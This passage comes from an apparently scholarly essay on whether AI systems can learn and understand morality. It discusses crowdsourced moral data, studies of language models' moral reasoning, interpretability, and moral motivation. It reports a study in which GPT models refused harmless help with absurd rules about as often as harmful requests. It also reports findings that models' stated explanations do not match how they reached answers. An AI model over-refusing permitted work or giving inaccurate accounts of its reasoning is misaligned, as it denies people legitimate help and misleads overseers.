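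A column for people's reasons would probably have been the most useful addition to the researcher's data. Some defenders of slavery made factual claims, such as that enslaved people were content or could not look after themselves, which evidence could have refuted. Other parts of the defence were moral, and she would have needed her own moral judgement to see what was wrong with them. Records from later decades would have shown that opinion changed, but not that it improved. Talat and colleagues expect future generations to find some of today's common verdicts just as mistaken, and nobody can yet check a data set against those generations' opinions.

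### Correcting the verdicts

People's verdicts might still be evidence about what is right, as long as somebody corrects them. The philosopher John Rawls described a way to do this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, those she makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less credible on reflection, and continues until her principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as "work from both ends" and see Delphi as contributing to one end, the judgements.

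Reflective equilibrium doesn't violate Hume's rule, because it starts from moral judgements rather than from facts about who makes them. The judgement that slavery is wrong can count against a principle that permits slavery, but the fact that most people say it is wrong can do so only if we also have reason to trust their judgement.

Jiang and colleagues compare their method with a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, which they describe as crowdsourcing the opinions of a wide variety of people. But Rawls wanted judgements only from "competent judges", who had to be reasonable, well informed and able to sympathise with other people's interests, and only when they had considered the case carefully. Some crowdworkers may meet this standard, but a data set of their verdicts doesn't show which ones do.

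Somebody therefore has to choose the judges, and even a sensible rule for choosing them can go wrong. Rawls set aside judgements by people who stand to gain from the answer. In South Carolina this rule would have excluded the planter, but also the woman in the barn, who had far more at stake than he did. To keep her verdict and discard his, a designer has to judge that her interest in being free is legitimate and that his interest in owning her is not. That judgement is correct, but in making it the designer has already answered most of the question that the verdicts were supposed to help with.

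Developers make similar choices whenever they remove bias. Fraser and colleagues report that the Delphi team released updates to stop the system from producing racist and sexist judgements. Some of those judgements may have accurately predicted what certain people think, and those would be errors only by a moral standard. The team applied such a standard when it tested Delphi with statements about human rights and counted every disagreement as a mistake. These corrections seem justified, but they don't come from the data. A developer who removes racial prejudice but keeps common attitudes to animals has decided that the prejudice is a bias and the attitudes are acceptable.

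Under Kim and colleagues' principles, enslavement is an extreme violation of other agents' autonomy, so the South Carolina verdict would have been wrong however many people approved of it. But applying the autonomy principle requires knowing who counts as an agent, and a system that learned this from slaveholders could follow the principle perfectly and still return the woman.

### Aggregation as a fair procedure

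In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat moral judgments like these guesses, because moral questions have no single answer that anyone could verify.

Even someone who believes in moral facts should hesitate to use Galton's method, because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. Suppose 1,001 people judge an act independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. A researcher would see a split of roughly 55 to 45 in both cases. She could check a crowd's estimate of an ox's weight by weighing the ox, but she has no similar way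 to check its moral judgment.

Noothigattu and colleagues, who built the voting model from Moral Machine data, gave a different reason for aggregating. In a passage that LaCroix quotes, they propose it for use "even in the absence of such ground-truth principles". One defence is that a fair vote can be a legitimate way to settle a disagreement even if it doesn't find the truth, just as an election can produce a legitimate government without showing that the best candidate won. The idea is attractive for a car that can't avoid a crash, because the car has to do something and people disagree about what. It also makes the missing moral premise explicit, which is that a fair procedure should decide when people disagree and somebody has to act.

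The designer still has to make the procedure fair, which involves several moral choices. She decides who votes, and the Moral Machine counted anyone who had internet access and chose to visit the site. She decides how to combine the votes, and averaging people's weights can give a different winner from counting their choices. She also decides which questions are suitable for a vote. Fraser and colleagues note that respondents preferred hitting overweight people to hitting athletes, and argue that nobody should program that preference into a machine. A designer who agrees will remove body size from the model before counting the votes. She will then have set a limit on what a majority can do to a minority, without asking the majority.

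Talat and colleagues call a normative model built from existing judgements "populism without democracy". Voters know what they are deciding, can argue about it beforehand, and can change their minds at the next election. Crowdworkers have no control over what a developer does with their labels, and a person who gets an unfavourable verdict can't debate it. This seems a stronger objection to current data sets than to aggregation in general. A citizens' panel, for example, could hear evidence on how self-driving cars should behave, debate it, publish its reasons and meet again a few years later. That would be much slower than collecting clicks, and somebody would still have to choose the panel's members and decide its powers.

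### What is right and what people would do

The text used to train language models contains both descriptions of how people behave and judgements of how they ought to behave, and the models' answers can differ depending on which they reflect. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

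Each prompt described somebody who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crimes had four levels of severity, with frauds ranging from a travel expense padded by $20 to a travel budget padded by $20,000. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The models had to answer yes or no to one of three questions, which asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it. Each combination had 27 variants, giving 3 × 4 × 4 × 27 = 1,296 prompts.

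On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting someone is right or whether they would do it themselves, but only about half the time when asked whether people do it. In one case, a witness's best friend breaks into a home and steals the valuables. The model o3-mini answered that it is right to report him because personal relationships should not outweigh the responsibility to act, but that people would not report him because loyalty may override the impulse to do so. As the relationship became closer, the models predicted less reporting and used more loyalty-related words to explain their predictions.

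The figure of about half is the share of prompts that the models answered with yes, not the share of witnesses they predicted would report a crime. A model that estimated that 60% of witnesses would report each crime could reasonably answer yes every time. The study also provides little evidence that the predictions were accurate. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and their answers correlated strongly with the models' predictions, but according to the paper they decided whether someone *should* report each case, rather than whether someone would.

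The study also has smaller problems. The main text describes three runs of each prompt but the appendix describes only one, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to 82% of the questions about its own decision. The gap between the two kinds of answer is probably too large for these problems to explain.

The paper calls this gap an inconsistency and warns that advice from such models could seem detached from how people act. But one can consistently believe that most people would protect a friend and that they ought not to. If the models had decided what to do by predicting what most people do, they would have treated common behaviour as a standard of right conduct, which is the step Hume questioned.

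The models' answers about what is right don't settle that question either, because they also depend on people's judgements, both in the training text and in developers' later adjustments. When the researchers compared four versions of OLMo, an open model, the gap varied with the model's size and the kind of further training it had received. They didn't test a version without further training, so they couldn't isolate its effect. They also note that duties to family carry more weight in some cultures, including parts of East and South Asia, so a model that gives loyalty little weight is culturally selective. Someone from such a culture might think it wrong to report her brother over a $20 expense claim. Her estimate of how many sisters would keep quiet could match the models' predictions even if she rejected their answers about whether sisters should.

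## Does predicting moral judgements amount to understanding them?

The language model o3-mini output the verdict that it is right to report a best friend for burglary, along with a reason. A classifier trained only on verdicts could have produced the same verdict without a reason. The reason might be another prediction rather than a sign that o3-mini understands the judgement, because language models learn from text what reasons people usually give, just as classifiers learn what verdicts people give.

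Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, use mathematics to illustrate the problem. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes. Some people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so the system might answer 4 when predicting how one of them would solve 8 ÷ ½. Its prediction would be accurate even though the arithmetic was wrong. Anyone with a textbook can check that the correct answer is 16, but moral questions have no comparable answer key, so philosophers and computer scientists have looked for other signs of understanding.

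### Explaining a verdict, reaching it and using it

Alison Hills's influential account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) takes moral understanding to be understanding *why* an act is right or wrong, and describes it as a set of abilities. Suppose it was wrong to keep a wallet because the money belonged to somebody else, whom the finder could easily have contacted. The table applies these abilities to this case.

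| Ability | Example | Can a verdict-only system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation | Sees the point when a friend says the money still belonged to the owner | No |
| Explain the verdict in one's own words | Tells a child why the finder should have written to the owner | No |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hears these facts and concludes that keeping the wallet was wrong | Perhaps |
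| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | Concludes the same about keeping a neighbour's misdelivered parcel | Perhaps |
| Supply the reason, given the verdict | Hears that keeping the wallet was wrong and works out why | No |
| Supply the reason in a similar case | Does the same for the parcel | No |

If a system labels keeping a found wallet "wrong", the label alone shows only that the system perhaps understands the judgement. The system receives the whole description at once, so it may have answered "wrong" because the sentence contained "kept" and "wallet". A researcher could check by adding that the owner had told the finder to keep the money and seeing whether the label changes.

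Hills distinguishes this kind of understanding from knowledge. A person can learn from a trustworthy friend that keeping the parcel is wrong, and even why, and still not know whether it is wrong to keep a parcel with no name on it. A classifier is in a similar position, except that it learns from thousands of labellers instead of a friend.

A chatbot can produce a response for every row of the table, so Hills's list excludes the classifier but doesn't settle whether the chatbot understands. A stock explanation of why theft is wrong reads the same whether or not its author understands it. The rows about similar cases are the most useful, because a memorised explanation will eventually fail to fit a case.

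Paulina Sliwa replied in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that Hills's account is too narrow. For Sliwa, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. A nurse might always notice when a joke is humiliating a patient and stop it, but be able to say only that it "wasn't right". She would do badly on half of Hills's list, yet she seems to understand a good deal. Sliwa also thinks Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. If the nurse was once humiliated in hospital herself, that may be how she learned to recognise when it is happening to a patient.

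Sliwa's account doesn't require a system that gives only verdicts to explain them, but the system's ability must produce knowledge, and a correct output isn't always knowledge. A thermometer gives the right temperature without knowing it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine understanding* that philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs. Even if they do, the South Carolina classifier would not have the ability Sliwa describes, because the rule that made it right about stray horses also made it wrong about people escaping slavery.

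In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) thinks that someone can understand why an act is wrong and still lack part of moral understanding. He describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need, and then raise its price. The manager accepts that this would be wrong, and can explain that it's wrong because he couldn't justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't see this as any reason to stop. He thinks he should do whatever makes the most money, so he concludes that he should raise the price.

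According to Dishaw, the manager understands why the act is wrong but not how its wrongness bears on what he should do. To answer the objection that the manager does understand this but doesn't care, Dishaw imagines a second manager, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price and then gives in to temptation. The second manager's failing is purely one of motivation. The first never reaches that conclusion, which is a mistake in his thinking, whatever is also wrong with his motives.

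Another objection is that the manager can't understand why the act is wrong if he doesn't know what wrongness is. Dishaw replies that a person can explain a fact without fully understanding every concept in it. Alice may understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist for the pay and the chance to help people, even if Alice doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors. She would be missing something only if Zoe had chosen the job for the prestige of being a doctor. Similarly, the explanation of why the price rise is wrong involves the patients, not the fact that wrongness is a reason against acting.

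A classifier resembles the manager in that it draws no conclusion from its output. The program would run the same way if the label were "blue" instead of "wrong". A developer can connect it to an agent that avoids whatever the classifier labels wrong, but then the developer has drawn the conclusion that the manager failed to draw. A chatbot can at least write "so you shouldn't raise the price", although whether a system acts on such verdicts is a separate matter.

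In Dishaw's other main example, by contrast, a journalist named Anna is about to travel to a dangerous area. She knows that her parents will lie awake worrying if she tells them, and that she can't keep it from them without lying. She weighs these considerations carefully and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong decision. Anna can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, but she clearly understands much of her situation. She would still get zero on a test that scored only verdicts, while someone who told the truth because of a coin toss would get full marks.

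### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) that most tests measure only moral performance, and that researchers should also test for moral competence, which depends on the considerations behind the output. One obstacle is what they call the facsimile problem. A model's output can look identical whether the model is reasoning about a case or reproducing reasoning from its training data.

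Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, explained some of the proposed tests to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). In one, researchers would write unfamiliar cases that are likely to draw a familiar but wrong answer from a model. The paper's example involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. Suppose, for instance, that a man's father donates the sperm, making the man a half-brother of the child he raises. Someone might reasonably worry about how the child will feel. But a model that judged the family guilty of incest would have matched the case to a taboo that doesn't apply, since no relatives had sex.

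Researchers should also present the same case in different words and formats, because these changes alone can alter the answers. Haas and colleagues mention a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

Another test is to change one fact at a time and see whether the model's verdict changes. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects her surprise party. A competent model's verdict should take the party into account, but not irrelevant facts such as the day of the week.

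A test of moral understanding needs both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that should not. Suppose a researcher writes 50 pairs of cases that differ in a relevant fact and 50 that differ in an irrelevant one. A system that always answers "wrong" passes all the irrelevant pairs and fails all the relevant ones. A system that changes its verdict whenever the text changes does the reverse. Each scores 50 out of 100, but would get a perfect score on one half of the test alone.

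This method is attractive because people who disagree about a verdict can often agree about which facts matter. Someone who thinks even party lies are wrong will still accept that whether it is Tuesday is irrelevant. But the test can show only that a verdict depends on the right fact, as the lifeboat network's verdict depended on the bribe, not that the system understands why the fact matters. Haas and colleagues also accept that relevance can vary between cultures, and suggest that researchers may need a global effort to write culturally specific tests.

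May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. There was little evidence either way when Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed the research in *Beyond Verdicts*. They found 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the ethics of language models, and tallied what they examined.

| What the papers examined | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 68 |
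| Justifications for the verdicts | 33 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Ability to weigh the morally relevant features | 23 |
| Ability to tell when more information is necessary | 3 |
| Whether the justification really produced the verdict | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues also criticised the test cases, because almost every paper gave the model a story in which somebody had already picked out the facts that mattered. They compared this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their assessment, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract the moral details.

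### Finding what matters in a messy case

Kilov and colleagues, who include all three authors of that survey, tried to test more of the work. They asked models and people to do five things with each case:

- identify its morally relevant features
- say how important each feature is, by dividing 100 points among them
- give reasons why the features matter
- combine the reasons into a judgement about what to do
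- say what further information would help

The first experiment used twelve cases from published data sets. In one, Emma, a technology reviewer, receives a product she thinks could harm users and must choose between criticising it publicly and protecting her relationship with the company. The question states the relevant features almost explicitly.

The second experiment used twelve new cases full of irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan, a volunteer at a cat rescue, visits a home on a warm day to see whether it is suitable for a cat. He hears a train and some dogs. Boxes and bags cover the floor. The family's three children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what Ethan should do now, and answering it well requires noticing that the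 children matter more than the cat.

Six language models answered each case, as did members of the public and, in the second experiment, professional philosophers. Nearly 600 people per experiment then compared the answers two at a time, without being told that some came from machines, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues summarised the choices with a number β for each system, set at zero for the public's answers. It gives the chance that a judge prefers the system's answer to the public's:

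P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

This is the same curve as for the noisily rational finder. The table converts the published β values for the first task, identifying relevant features, into these chances.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
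| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. In the second, three models did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. On the later steps, no model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying what further information would help.

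Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. The reversal is smaller than that conclusion suggests. Even Claude's answers still won about four in ten comparisons against human answers that the researchers had hand-picked as the best of several for each case. We also can't be sure that irrelevant detail caused the drop, because the two experiments used entirely different cases, and most of the judges lived in North America for the first and in Britain for the second.

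Philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with such cases, or judges without that training don't recognise when it has helped.

A cleaner experiment would compare the same cases with and without distracting material. Seth Lazar, a co-author of both papers, describes one in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), where he also says that twelve cases were too few. His group generated more than 4,000 new cases, ranging from family life to public affairs, and kept the best 1,000. They had newer models list the morally relevant features of each case, then added irrelevant details, other distractions or a surrounding chat transcript, and asked again. The two lists mostly agreed, and Lazar writes that the models "see right through the noise". The additions completely disrupted the answers of a much smaller model, with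 half a billion parameters.

This is good evidence against the idea that language models generally fail when a case is cluttered. It is weaker evidence that they find the right features, because the experiment only compares a model's answer with its earlier one. A model that overlooked Ethan's children in both versions would score perfectly for consistency. Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy to distinguish between good models, and that even a cluttered paragraph is tidier than real life.

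Lazar's group has also been labelling short first-person videos, where most of what the camera records is irrelevant. They have finished 190 clips, but he says they can't yet make definitive claims about how well models reason from them.

### Scoring the reasoning

Researchers who doubt that verdicts show understanding can grade the reasoning instead. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built MoReBench (2025) to do this. It contains 1,000 scenarios, each with a rubric written by experts, and 23,018 weighted criteria in total. If a rubric gave 3 points for noticing that a patient never consented, 2 for considering her family and 1 for suggesting a second opinion, an answer that did only the first two would score 5 out of 6, or 83%. Two answers can reach opposite conclusions and both score well.

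MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary from Lazar's research group, reports that the best models scored between 60% and 70% overall. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. It infers that models have learned to produce inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them.

Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. Lazar and Menghang Zhu also noticed that the experts and the models had done different tasks. The experts listed everything a good analysis should cover, while the models wrote an analysis. An analysis that leaves out an obvious point loses marks even if its author would have included that point in a checklist. When Lazar and Zhu asked models to write rubrics too, and scored those against the experts' rubrics, the best result rose to 89%.

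*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also found that some of the experts' criteria were ambiguous, and that models' ordinary scores improved significantly after the wording was tightened. It concludes that current models can identify moral considerations and weigh them reasonably when given a structured dilemma, but it does not extend this to messier situations, where a model has to work out for itself what matters. This seems about right, and it makes the 41.5% figure look like poor evidence for a general failure of reasoning.

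A high score for a model's reasoning wouldn't show that the reasoning led to its verdict. MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 50 models' answers to 640 versions of the trolley problem. Models appealed more often to duties and rules when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least some of these explanations probably don't describe what produced the answer. A model's account of its reasons therefore needs at least as much caution as a person's account of their motives.

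Hills asks for the ability to give the *right* explanation of why an act is wrong, which a model might have even if the explanation played no part in its verdict. Haas and colleagues define competence more strictly, requiring the output to be based on the relevant considerations, so a model could pass Hills's tests and fail theirs.

### Learning from examples without a shared life

Joris Graff argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) that a machine that learns morality from examples may generalise to new cases in undesirable ways because it doesn't share what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a "form of life", roughly the common needs, reactions and practices that people grow up with.

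Wittgenstein's famous illustration is about numbers. A teacher shows a pupil how to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, correctly, up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher meant the nth number to be

a(n) = 2n

but everything up to 1,000 also fits

a(n) = 2n + 2 × max(0, n − 500)

Two formulas can give the same first 500 numbers and then differ. More examples would only move the point where rules can differ, since more than one rule fits any finite list. People rarely notice this because nearly everyone finds the same continuation natural.

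Moral examples have the same gap. Suppose a child has learned from examples about wallets, parcels and library books to return things to their owners. Plato asked whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. The child will probably see that she shouldn't, because she knows what weapons do and doesn't want anyone to get hurt, and none of that was in the examples. A classifier trained on the same examples could fit them all perfectly and still label returning the weapon as right.

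Graff's argument seems right about narrow classifiers. Guarini's network was trained on some cases of killing and nothing else about human life. Language models are a harder case for him because they are also trained on text about knives, anger, madness and friendship, written by people who do share a form of life. Lazar's results suggest that this second-hand acquaintance helps a great deal. On 1,000 new cases, with or without clutter, current models produced consistent lists of what matters, and he thinks they probably reason about such questions better than the median person. This would be surprising if handling unfamiliar moral cases in writing required living a human life.

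But Wittgenstein's pupil also continued the number series correctly until he reached 1,000. Lazar's group generated its cases from a grid of known moral concerns and areas of life, so they were new stories about familiar kinds of problem. Graff worries about how a system would judge problems less like the familiar ones.

Lazar and his colleagues have some evidence on this question from an experiment on coherence. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most worth choosing. An invented example is saving 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 people from a disease. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pairing. A coherent model that picks saving 10 people over a new concert hall 80% of the time should pick saving 50 people over the hall at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping to the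 order, while one not yet trained as an assistant scored 10%.

Models seemed less coherent on statements further from what developers train them on. Lazar suspects that this training gives a model a consistent character only near the examples it covers, and that elsewhere the model may draw on the mix of viewpoints in the text it was first trained on. His group has yet to test this hypothesis, which is close to what Graff predicted. Chance could also explain some of the lapses. If a model's true rates of choosing two neighbouring versions were 50% and 60%, samples of 20 would put them in the wrong order about one time in five.

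Rules that don't deserve obedience provide a clearer example of bad generalisation. Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models would help people get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. Grok was about equally willing to help with both, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better.

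A person who understands what a rule is for can usually tell when it no longer serves any purpose. The GPT models behaved more as if they had learned from many examples of refusal to keep refusing. Lazar attributes this to how developers train the models rather than to any limit on what they could understand, and the differences between companies support him. If he is right, the models may well be able to recognise a pointless rule when asked directly. Graff's argument would then apply more to what developers teach by example than to what models learn from reading.

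### Evidence from inside the models

So far, understanding has been judged by what a system produces. Chen and colleagues call this an ability-based account and contrast it with model-based accounts, in which understanding depends on what is inside the system. They explain the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations, and the other calculates it from Newton's formula, d = ½gt². When tested on times that are in the table, the lookup program is right in 83% of cases and the formula program in only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

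Most people would probably say that the formula is a better candidate for understanding falling objects than the table, because it captures how distance depends on time, although anyone who equates understanding with test scores has to choose the table. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, it gives no distance for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres. On a model-based account, the formula would be the better candidate even if nobody ever asked about 2.5 seconds.

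Researchers can apply this to language models through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review the evidence and argue that models do more than count which words occur together. They compare the structures inside models to several forms of human understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear, such as its name in several languages. Factual understanding connects things that happen to be related in the world. Principled understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a general method that produces them.

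Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a striking example of a general method in a small network that learned to add numbers "around a clock" with 113 hours, so that 112 + 3 = 2. At first the network simply memorised its training sums and failed on others. With much more training it began to get new sums right, and the researchers worked out how. It had come to represent each number a as an angle, wa, and to combine two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

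cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Nobody had programmed the network to do this. It had gone from something like the table of falling objects to something like the formula. Its scores on the training sums were already nearly perfect, so anyone who watched only those scores would have missed the change.

A moral counterpart might be an internal representation of consent that becomes active for a stolen wallet, an operation the patient refused and a diary somebody read in secret. Researchers would also have to show that the model uses this representation, since information can be present in a network without affecting the output. They could suppress it and see whether the model stops classifying the operation as wrong, or activate it and see whether the model starts classifying borrowing a book as theft. This would be much better evidence of competence than an eloquent paragraph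 about consent. It would also help with the facsimile problem, because a model can copy a paragraph from its training data more easily than it can copy a working mechanism.

Beckmann and Queloz's case is about concepts, facts and principles in general, so it doesn't establish that models have such a mechanism for consent or for anything else in ethics. They also stress that models differ profoundly from people, and point to "parallel mechanisms", in which several processes work on the same problem at once. Researchers at Anthropic found an example in 2025 when they traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

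A model could judge a theft in the same piecemeal way. One pathway might track whether the owner consented while another responds to the word "stole", and both would usually give the same verdict. The model's written explanation might describe neither pathway. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether such a model understands why the theft is wrong. Chen and colleagues allow for several senses of understanding, and a model could understand in one sense but not another. Some philosophers would also require conscious experience, and a diagram of pathways could not by itself show whether the model has it.

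Finding a general method inside a model would not show that the method is good. A network trained on the South Carolina survey might well develop a representation of legal ownership. An interpretability researcher could find it, confirm that the network's verdicts depend on it, and correctly report that the network had learned a principle, even though that principle supports slavery.

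## Does being moral require motivation and feeling, and could a trained system have them?

A network could represent consent accurately, use that representation in every verdict about theft, and still have no tendency to avoid stealing. People who think an act is wrong usually feel some reluctance to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether this reluctance is part of making a moral judgement, and about whether a creature that feels nothing could have moral motives.

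### Judging without motivation

*Motivational internalism* is the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. Many internalists add a condition, such as Michael Smith's in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the person be practically rational. This allows for people who judge an act right but are too depressed to care about anything. *Externalists* think a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. They think people who do avoid it also have a separate desire, such as a wish to do the right thing.

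Internalists claim that a rational person's sincere moral judgement always gives her some motivation to act on it, though a stronger desire can outweigh it. Someone who finds a wallet and judges that she should return it may still keep it because she wants the money more. Internalists must rule out the *amoralist*, who is rational and sincere but isn't motivated at all by his moral judgements. Externalists think such a person is clearly possible. Internalists often reply that when he calls an act "wrong", he means only that other people call it wrong.

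Smith's main argument is about people who change their minds. If a friend convinces a good person that she has been planning to vote for the wrong party, she will usually come to want to vote for the other one. Internalists can explain this easily, but externalists have to say that she wanted all along to do whatever is right. Smith objected that this makes her care about the wrong thing, because good people care about fairness and other people's welfare, and not only about doing right as such. Externalists can answer that she may care about both, and that a wish to do right is useful when she doesn't yet know what fairness requires.

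Internalists hold that moral judgement requires motivation, so for them a classifier that labels acts but wants nothing makes no moral judgements. They would say that its label "wrong", like the amoralist's use of the word, only reports what others would call wrong. For externalists, the lack of motivation doesn't rule out moral judgement, although the classifier may lack the beliefs or understanding it needs. Both sides agree that the classifier has no moral motivation.

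A developer may be able to give a classifier something like motivation. In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Searle: a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Training treats a classifier's output like a belief, because the program adjusts the output when it differs from the label. If a developer connects the classifier to a robot that changes its plans until the classifier no longer labels them "wrong", the combined system also has something a little like a desire.

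A thermostat also has something like a desire in this sense, but people don't consider it praiseworthy. Podschwadek thinks a praiseworthy agent must endorse moral rules because it sees value in them. An agent that follows them because it fears punishment, or because its designer hardwired them, doesn't qualify.

### Credit for a right act

*Moral worth* is the credit somebody deserves for doing the right thing. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, quoted in *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), says that a praiseworthy agent acts for the reasons that make her action right. Julia Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). If returning a wallet is right because the money belongs to somebody who needs it, a finder deserves credit for returning it for that reason, but not for returning it to get a reward.

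Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Huck believes he is doing wrong, because he grew up among people who regard Jim as somebody's property. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit anyway, because he has come to see Jim as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes helping him right. A classifier trained on Huck's stated verdicts would learn the slaveholders' morality, although his conduct is much better than his verdicts.

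A robot might return wallets because its classifier labels keeping them "wrong". Its reason, if it has one, seems to be the label, but keeping a wallet is wrong because of the owner's claim to it. A defender could reply that the label depends on ownership, so the robot responds to ownership indirectly. Huck also responds to Jim's situation indirectly, through sympathy, and he couldn't have explained his reasons very well either.

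That defence is reasonable if the classifier is part of the robot as sympathy is part of Huck. It is less convincing if the robot would act on any label its developer connected. If the developer swapped in a classifier that labels acts "wrong" when they involve left-handed people, such a robot would avoid those acts just as reliably, which suggests that the owner's claim never mattered to it.

Markovits doesn't require reliability for moral worth. In one of her examples, a man risks his life to rescue strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. She thinks he still deserves credit for the rescue. A machine might therefore earn credit for an act it did for the right reason, even if it would have behaved badly in slightly different circumstances.

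### What psychopathy research shows

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt and empathy. If moral judgement depends on guilt and empathy, people with psychopathy should make poor moral judgements. If they judge normally but don't care, they might be real amoralists.

Early evidence suggested that psychopaths make poor moral judgements. *Psychopaths and blame* describes research that asked people whether various acts would be acceptable if somebody in authority allowed them. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting would still be wrong. The psychologist James Blair studied a small sample of psychopaths, who tended to say that every transgression would still be wrong even with permission. They may not have seen how harming somebody differs from breaking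 other rules, or, as offenders, they may have had a good reason to sound strict about rules.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to prevent such strategic answers by making 109 imprisoned offenders choose between the two categories, so that nobody could call everything a moral wrong. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but IQ and some facets of psychopathy did. They concluded that the data were insufficient to show that psychopaths *cannot* know what is morally wrong. This does not show that psychopaths do know, because a participant could pass by predicting how other people classify the acts, as a classifier does.

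The most quoted study, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital and with 35 men from the general population. In a stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in the two comparison groups but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders, which fits their flat emotional profile.

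All the men answered 21 dilemmas. Fourteen involved "personal" harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, and seven involved "impersonal" harm, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly. They also gave similar answers when asked directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

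Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care. There are several problems with this:

- *The groups were small.* A comparison of 14 men with 35 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.
- *It is unclear how psychopathic the 14 men were.* The study used a cut-off of 26 on a checklist that ends at 40, and reports an average of 27.1 with a standard deviation of 8.6. Those figures are inconsistent, because scores between 26 and 40 with that average could have a standard deviation of at most about 4.
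- *The dilemmas asked "Would you do it?"*, which is a question about choice. A man could think that pushing somebody off a bridge is wrong and say that he would do it.
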